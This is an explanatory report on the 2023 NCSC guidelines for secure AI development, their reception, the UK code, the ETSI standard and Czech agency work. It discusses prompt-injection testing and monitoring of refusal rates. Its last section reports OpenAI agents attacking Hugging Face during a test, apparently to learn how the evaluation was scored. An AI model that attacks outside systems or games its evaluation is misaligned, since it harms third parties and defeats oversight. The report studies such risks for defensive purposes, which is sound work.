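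In its strictest form, the guarantee compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. For a training method $M$ and any set of possible results $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, one letter can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. At $\varepsilon=1$, one letter can multiply that probability by up to 2.7, and at $\varepsilon=10$ by up to about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. A provider who advertises differential privacy without giving $\varepsilon$ has therefore revealed very little about how strong the protection is.

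The noise makes the model less accurate, usually most on rare kinds of letter, and training takes more computing. The protection also weakens for people who appear often. If one resident wrote 20 of the letters, the bound for that person at $\varepsilon=0.1$ per letter is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Differential privacy doesn't protect the assistant's logs or stop someone from copying the model's general behaviour. NCSC concedes that such guarantees can be "difficult or expensive to apply" and recommends the technique only where appropriate. The city office would probably do better to remove names and birth numbers from the letters before training.

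### Incidents, release and default settings

In the incident guideline, NCSC assumes that something will go wrong and asks for offline backups, responders trained in AI incidents, response plans for different scenarios, and good audit logs for customers at no extra charge. The city office's plan might name the person who switches the assistant off and have clerks return to filing by hand and recheck every letter since the last successful test.

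Incident responders may want to use AI tools, which can leak data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines to analyse the July attack. This kept the attacker data, including the credentials in it, from going to an outside provider.

The guideline sets no deadline for telling customers. Notion, which makes workplace software, learned on 6 November that attackers might have reached its customers' data through Fireworks. The attackers had got into the development machines 13 days earlier.

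Before release, providers should put a system through "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarks and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack it. The city office could feed its assistant a few hundred letters with hidden instructions and count how often it follows them. NCSC expressly puts safety and fairness tests out of scope, mentioning them as something providers do in addition but not explaining how. The assistant could therefore pass every security test and still produce worse summaries for residents who write imperfect Czech. Security and safety still overlap somewhat, since the guidelines also ask providers to prevent malicious use of their systems, which many AI companies treat as a safety matter.

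Under the fifth deployment guideline, the most secure setting should ideally be the only one. Where users need a choice, the default should withstand common threats. For example, an office that never wants its assistant to close a case should leave that function out rather than make it a setting. Providers should also tell users which security tasks users are responsible for and where their data may go, including whether it will be used to retrain a model or may be read by employees.

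### Watching for changes in behaviour

The NCSC wants providers to measure a running system's outputs so that they notice both sudden and gradual changes. An intruder could cause these changes, or they could come from data drift, a natural change in what people send to the system.

Suppose a large public assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and normally refuses 2% of them, or about 200. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}=14$, so about 95% of days should have between 172 and 228 refusals. A day with 300 refusals is about seven standard deviations above normal, which would almost never happen by chance, so someone should investigate. The cause may be innocent, such as a news story that prompted many odd questions. Real requests also aren't fully independent, because one frustrated user may try the same thing forty times, so it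 is better to measure the normal spread over several weeks than to rely on the formula.

Now suppose refusals rise by only two a day.

| Day | Expected refusals | Change from the day before | Distance from the baseline of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | +2 | 0.1 standard deviations |
| 10 | 220 | +2 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 21 | 242 | +2 | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 50 | 300 | +2 | 7.1 standard deviations |

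The difference between two ordinary days has a standard deviation of about 20, so comparing one day with the next will never detect a change of two. By day 50 the assistant refuses as many requests as on the alarming day above, though no single day has looked unusual. An alarm set three standard deviations above a fixed baseline would go off around day 21. A baseline recalculated every week from the previous seven days would miss the drift, because the baseline would rise with the refusals. The provider needs a baseline from a period it has checked, and should change that baseline only deliberately.

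This works much less well for a small organisation. With 400 letters a week and the same 2% rate, the city office would expect eight refusals, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A rise to 12 is the same 50% increase, but only 1.4 standard deviations. The office would learn more from running a fixed set of test letters every week. Counting refusals also wouldn't reveal a single hidden instruction that the assistant had followed.

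### Logs, updates and openness about flaws

To investigate an attack like that, the office needs to know what the assistant read. The NCSC therefore asks providers to monitor and log inputs, including prompts, "in line with privacy and data protection requirements", although logging more inputs makes those requirements harder to meet.

The Fireworks breaches show the risk of keeping such records. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. The damage spread further at Cursor, a coding company. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), explains that a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from coding agents. Those records contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

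The city office could remove passwords and birth numbers before storing anything, keep the rest for 30 days, and then keep only daily counts. But if it discovered an attack two months later, it would have little to examine.

The agencies want automatic updates by default because customers often leave known vulnerabilities unpatched, and NÚKIB advised faster patching in 2026. But a new model or prompt can change a system's behaviour even when the model or prompt has no faults. For example, the system's summaries may stop including reply deadlines. NCSC therefore advises treating major updates like new versions and offering customers previews and versioned APIs, which let them stay on one version while they test the next.

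The city office could install security fixes for ordinary software automatically but hold back a new model until it had handled the test letters correctly. This delay could leave the office more exposed to prompt injection, since the new model may resist it better than the old one. Automatic updates can also deliver an attack, as they would have to anyone who automatically fetched the rewritten chat template, so the office should check an update's signature as well as its behaviour.

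The last guideline asks providers to join information-sharing communities, let security researchers look for and report flaws, and publish bulletins when needed. Bulletins also inform attackers. With ordinary software, researchers usually tell the maker privately and publish once a fix is available. This works less well for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix, so a published attack could keep working for a long time against every product built on the same model. But if nobody published anything, a city IT manager would have no reason to limit what the assistant can do.

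Providers can publish the type of weakness and the defence against it. If a detail would help an attacker, they can share it only with those who need it. Anthropic did roughly this with distillation. It described the warning signs publicly, with an approximate version of one prompt, and shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

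## How the guidelines were received and what came after them

### Reactions in November 2023

Most people who commented on the guidelines in the first days after publication welcomed them. They disagreed about how much was new and whether the guidelines were detailed enough to act on.

American officials made the strongest claims for the guidelines. One called them the "first detailed international agreement" on keeping AI safe from rogue actors, according to the law firm Akin's client note *United States, UK, and others Unveil International Agreement* (2023). Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said they were the first affirmation she had seen that AI should be about more than "cool features", speed to market and low costs.

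The claim to be first depends on the word "detailed". Twenty-eight countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration earlier that month, and the G7 had published a code of conduct for AI developers at the end of October, but neither gave developers comparable advice on security. Fewer governments backed the guidelines than the declaration. China signed only the declaration, and SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) noted its absence from the guidelines.

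That article was also the least favorable of the early reactions. It rejected the phrase "historic agreement" and described the guidelines as a "curious collection of common sense suggestions". It called the 20-page document "the barest of outlines" of what a technology manager has to do, but still considered it useful and suggested that a company could build its own security playbook from it.

Lawyers and the trade press were more neutral. Akin told clients that the agreement was nonbinding and its recommendations general. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*, written for security managers, called the guidelines "broad" and summarised all 17 without evaluating them.

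Security practitioners were warmer. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, called the document "helpful and timely" in *News Reaction* (2023) and praised it for defining specific actions. Anley added that its examples matched problems NCC Group was finding in real systems, including leaks of training data, data poisoning and flaws that let an attacker run code. That match is stronger evidence of the document's usefulness than the praise, because NCC Group tests systems professionally.

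The guidelines range from specific actions, such as publishing a hash of a model file, to vague ones, such as applying "appropriate" restrictions. That would explain why Anley and SiliconANGLE's writer seem to contradict each other on how specific the text is.

Other companies' comments were less informative. Toby Lewis of the security firm Darktrace told TechRepublic that the guidelines were "a welcome blueprint" and that he wanted developers to go further and explain how their AI reaches its answers. Kevin Surace, chair of the startup Token, told SiliconANGLE that the guidelines also dealt with bias in models, although the agencies had put fairness tests out of scope. Most of the companies quoted sell security or data products, and all commented before anyone could have tried the guidelines on a real project.

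Familiar advice was part of the agencies' aim. Lindy Cameron called the guidelines a step towards "a truly global, common understanding" of the risks and defences. The agencies built them on software security principles they had already published, so a company with working security procedures can extend those to AI instead of inventing a second set. This is a good answer to the complaint that the guidelines are common sense, but not to the complaint that they lack detail.

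There is little sign of Czech press coverage or of academic work assessing the guidelines as a whole. Their use in later official documents is easier to trace, especially in Britain.

### A British code and a European standard

In May 2024 the British government opened a consultation on a draft code of practice for AI security. The consultation paper, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, states that the draft was based on the guidelines. Four in five respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025.

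The code draws on the 2023 guidelines. Five of its 13 principles have the same titles as guidelines from 2023, such as "Secure your supply chain" and "Document your data, models and prompts". Seven of the first nine principles list "NCSC 2023" among their sources. The code also has a principle on human responsibility and another on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. It has no separate principle on technical debt, which had its own guideline in 2023.

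The code divides responsibility into more roles than the guidelines, which mostly distinguish providers from users. It has separate roles for developers, "system operators" who deploy AI in their own organisation, and "data custodians" who control the data. One organisation can hold several roles. The city office with the letter-sorting assistant would be an operator, a custodian of the letters and, because it adapted a model for its own purposes, probably a developer too.

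The wording also changed, and each provision now uses either "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so companies may ignore even the requirements. But if a company claims to follow the code, others can now check parts of that claim.

| Subject | Guidelines (2023) | UK code (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Record where the data came from | Record how and where the developer obtained it, preferably with the web address and the date |
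| Poorly documented models | Prefer well-documented components from "verified" developers | Justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards |
| Access to other systems | "Appropriate restrictions" on actions | Grant only the permissions the system needs to function, and assess their risk |
| Attacks through queries | "Controls on the query interface" | Apply controls to the API, for example a limit on the rate of requests |
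| Reports of flaws | Let researchers look for flaws and report them | Publish a clear policy for reporting them |

An auditor at the city office could ask for the list of permissions and check whether the assistant can close a case. If it can, and sorting letters doesn't require that permission, the office has failed the provision.

The code still leaves a lot to judgement. Operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls, and developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection. An organisation with a high tolerance for risk could therefore do rather little and still comply.

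From the start, the British government intended the code to become an international standard. Its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) includes a plan to submit the code and an implementation guide to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published a technical specification that spring. According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, the specification has 13 core principles, divided into 72 trackable principles.

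ETSI then turned the specification into a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it adopted on 8 December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the guidelines and the British code as the two documents on which the standard builds. The guidelines supplied much of the structure, but the standard lists them among 25 background references, none of which a company needs to follow to conform.

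ETSI also has a companion document on how to assess whether an AI system conforms, and the 2023 guidelines had no equivalent. With a common method, two assessors of the same system are more likely to reach the same result, and buyers can compare suppliers.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The ideas in the 2023 guidelines can therefore reach Czechia through the standard, independently of NÚKIB's signature. Like the guidelines, the standard is voluntary, but a Czech office could require it in a tender, and a supplier who signed the contract would then have to comply.

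ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system and everyone in its supply chain. This claim and the American official's can both be right, since the official was referring to the first detailed agreement rather than the first standard.

### What EU law will require

The AI Act's binding rules on cybersecurity are in Article 15. High-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. The article specifically covers data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Each member state decides to what extent public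 bodies can be fined.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. An assistant that summarises letters and suggests a department would probably not count as high-risk, but an AI system that the city office used to assess whether residents qualify for essential benefits normally would. The guidelines cover both systems in the same way.

The duties will also start later than planned. An amendment in force since July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, providers of high-risk AI in the EU can follow the voluntary texts and must comply with whatever general cybersecurity law applies to them.

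Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding but, like the guidelines, relies on the imprecise word "appropriate". Under the Act, however, a regulator, and ultimately a court, can decide that a provider's measures fell short.

### Later joint papers

The lead agencies continued to write about AI security, often in smaller groups. In April 2024 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which expands on the guidelines' sections on deployment and operation. NÚKIB did not co-author that paper. Only three agencies, all American, issued the September 2026 advisory on distillation.

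NÚKIB also continued to co-sign papers, mostly on other subjects. NÚKIB's *Zpráva o stavu kybernetické bezpečnosti České republiky 2025*, its report on the state of Czech cybersecurity that year, mentions several:

- Australian papers on secure network design, on devices at the edge of a network, and on software that collects and analyses security alerts
- an American paper encouraging wider use of software bills of materials
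- joint warnings about Russian military hackers, the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and pro-Russian activists

None of these papers is about AI. The closest is the one on bills of materials, which the guidelines also suggest for documenting AI systems. Like the report on 2023, this one does not give a complete list, so it could omit a joint AI paper.

### NÚKIB's own work on AI

NÚKIB's most forceful step on AI was a legal warning on 10 July 2025 about the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer (NÚKIB, 2025). The warning covers the use of DeepSeek's apps, websites and API on devices with access to critical and other important information systems. NÚKIB rated the threat "High", and organisations regulated under the Cybersecurity Act must include it in their risk analyses and take adequate measures against it.

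This is a legal duty, not a ban. The Czech government had imposed a ban a day earlier by approving a resolution against using these products on state-owned devices. Ministries and other central authorities had 30 days to carry it out.

NÚKIB was mainly worried about weak protection of users' data, the collection of details that could identify them, and Chinese law, which gives state authorities access to such data. The guidelines tell providers to vet their suppliers but do not single out any country.

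Both the warning and the ban exempt DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. A regulated office would have to weigh the threat before sending residents' letters to DeepSeek's API, but it could run a downloaded DeepSeek model without going against the warning. The guidelines are more useful in the second case because any downloaded model may contain hostile code. NÚKIB's notice on the warning doesn't mention the guidelines.

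The government then approved NÚKIB's *National Cyber Security Strategy Czechia* (2026) in September 2025, with effect from 2026. NÚKIB writes in it that AI tools once available only to rich states have become cheap enough for less capable attackers, and that the state will use AI to detect attacks. The strategy has much less on protecting AI systems themselves, which is the guidelines' subject. It doesn't cite the guidelines, but it lists only six sources, so the omission means little.

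The omission is more surprising in Úřad vlády České republiky's *Etické a odpovědné využívání AI ve veřejné správě* (2026), a guide for public officials from February 2026, because NÚKIB helped write it. The Czech Office of the Government coordinated the guide, and one of its nine named authors works at NÚKIB. The non-binding guide advises officials to use only tools their organisation has approved, to keep names and birth numbers out of tools the organisation does not manage, and to treat AI as an eager but inexperienced intern whose work always needs checking. Its listed sources include guidance from Ireland, New South Wales and Singapore, but not the guidelines that NÚKIB had signed.

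According to the Czech guide, a public body is usually a user of AI, and is a provider only in the exceptional case where it has a system developed and supplies it to others. Under the 2023 guidelines, putting a system into service under its own name is enough to make it a provider. The city office might therefore rely on the Czech guide, wrongly conclude that it was only a user, and leave the security work to the company that made the model.

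NÚKIB's view of AI changed sharply during 2026. In its report on 2025, the agency described AI as a stable technology with signs of stagnation and judged it likely (55–70%) that investment would fall in 2026. It advised Czech firms to adopt AI in moderation and stay able to return to their old processes. On 18 June 2026, the agency published *Nové AI frontier modely významně navyšují schopnost autonomně detekovat a zneužívat zranitelnosti*, on models that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves. It was responding to Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly exploited newly found flaws in about 72% of cases in testing.

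| NÚKIB's estimate, June 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| State and non-state attackers will obtain these abilities, if they don't have them already | Almost certain (90–100%) |
| Further commercial models with these abilities will be widely released within a year | Almost certain (90–100%) |
| The time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation will shrink considerably | Very likely (75–85%) |
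| Newly found flaws will soon overwhelm the systems for fixing them | Very likely (75–85%) |
| State-sponsored attackers from countries with an advanced AI sector may have these abilities today | Likely (55–70%) |

NÚKIB takes the percentages from a fixed scale that assigns a range to each phrase, so they express the analysts' judgement rather than a calculation. Only the second estimate has a deadline. The last estimate would be hard to prove wrong because it gives a probability that something "may" be true.

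NÚKIB thought Czechia was most likely to be harmed by an attack on a large international supplier, such as a cloud company or payment system, that also affected its Czech customers. The agency advised organisations to work out which flaws endanger them, install fixes faster without destabilising their systems, and test their own networks with the new models once these are publicly available. It also advised software makers to have AI review their code before they sell it, if they can afford to.

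Some of this advice resembles the secure by design principle, but it is standard in security, and an analyst could have written it without the guidelines. The guidelines are not among the June report's sources, which are mostly company posts and news articles. An innocent explanation is that the report is about attacks carried out with AI, whereas the guidelines are mainly about attacks on AI systems.

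### When a developer's own agents attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running. The evaluator METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The attack differed from the threat the guidelines mostly cover, which is an outsider attacking a provider's system.

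The guidelines' advice on threat modelling, separate environments, limited permissions, monitoring and incident response still applies, because those measures can restrict or reveal a harmful action no matter who or what starts it. The guidelines lack advice on containing capable agents, including agents that cooperate with one another, while their developer is still testing them. They also do not clearly require providers to protect and promptly warn outsiders whom the providers' own agents might attack.
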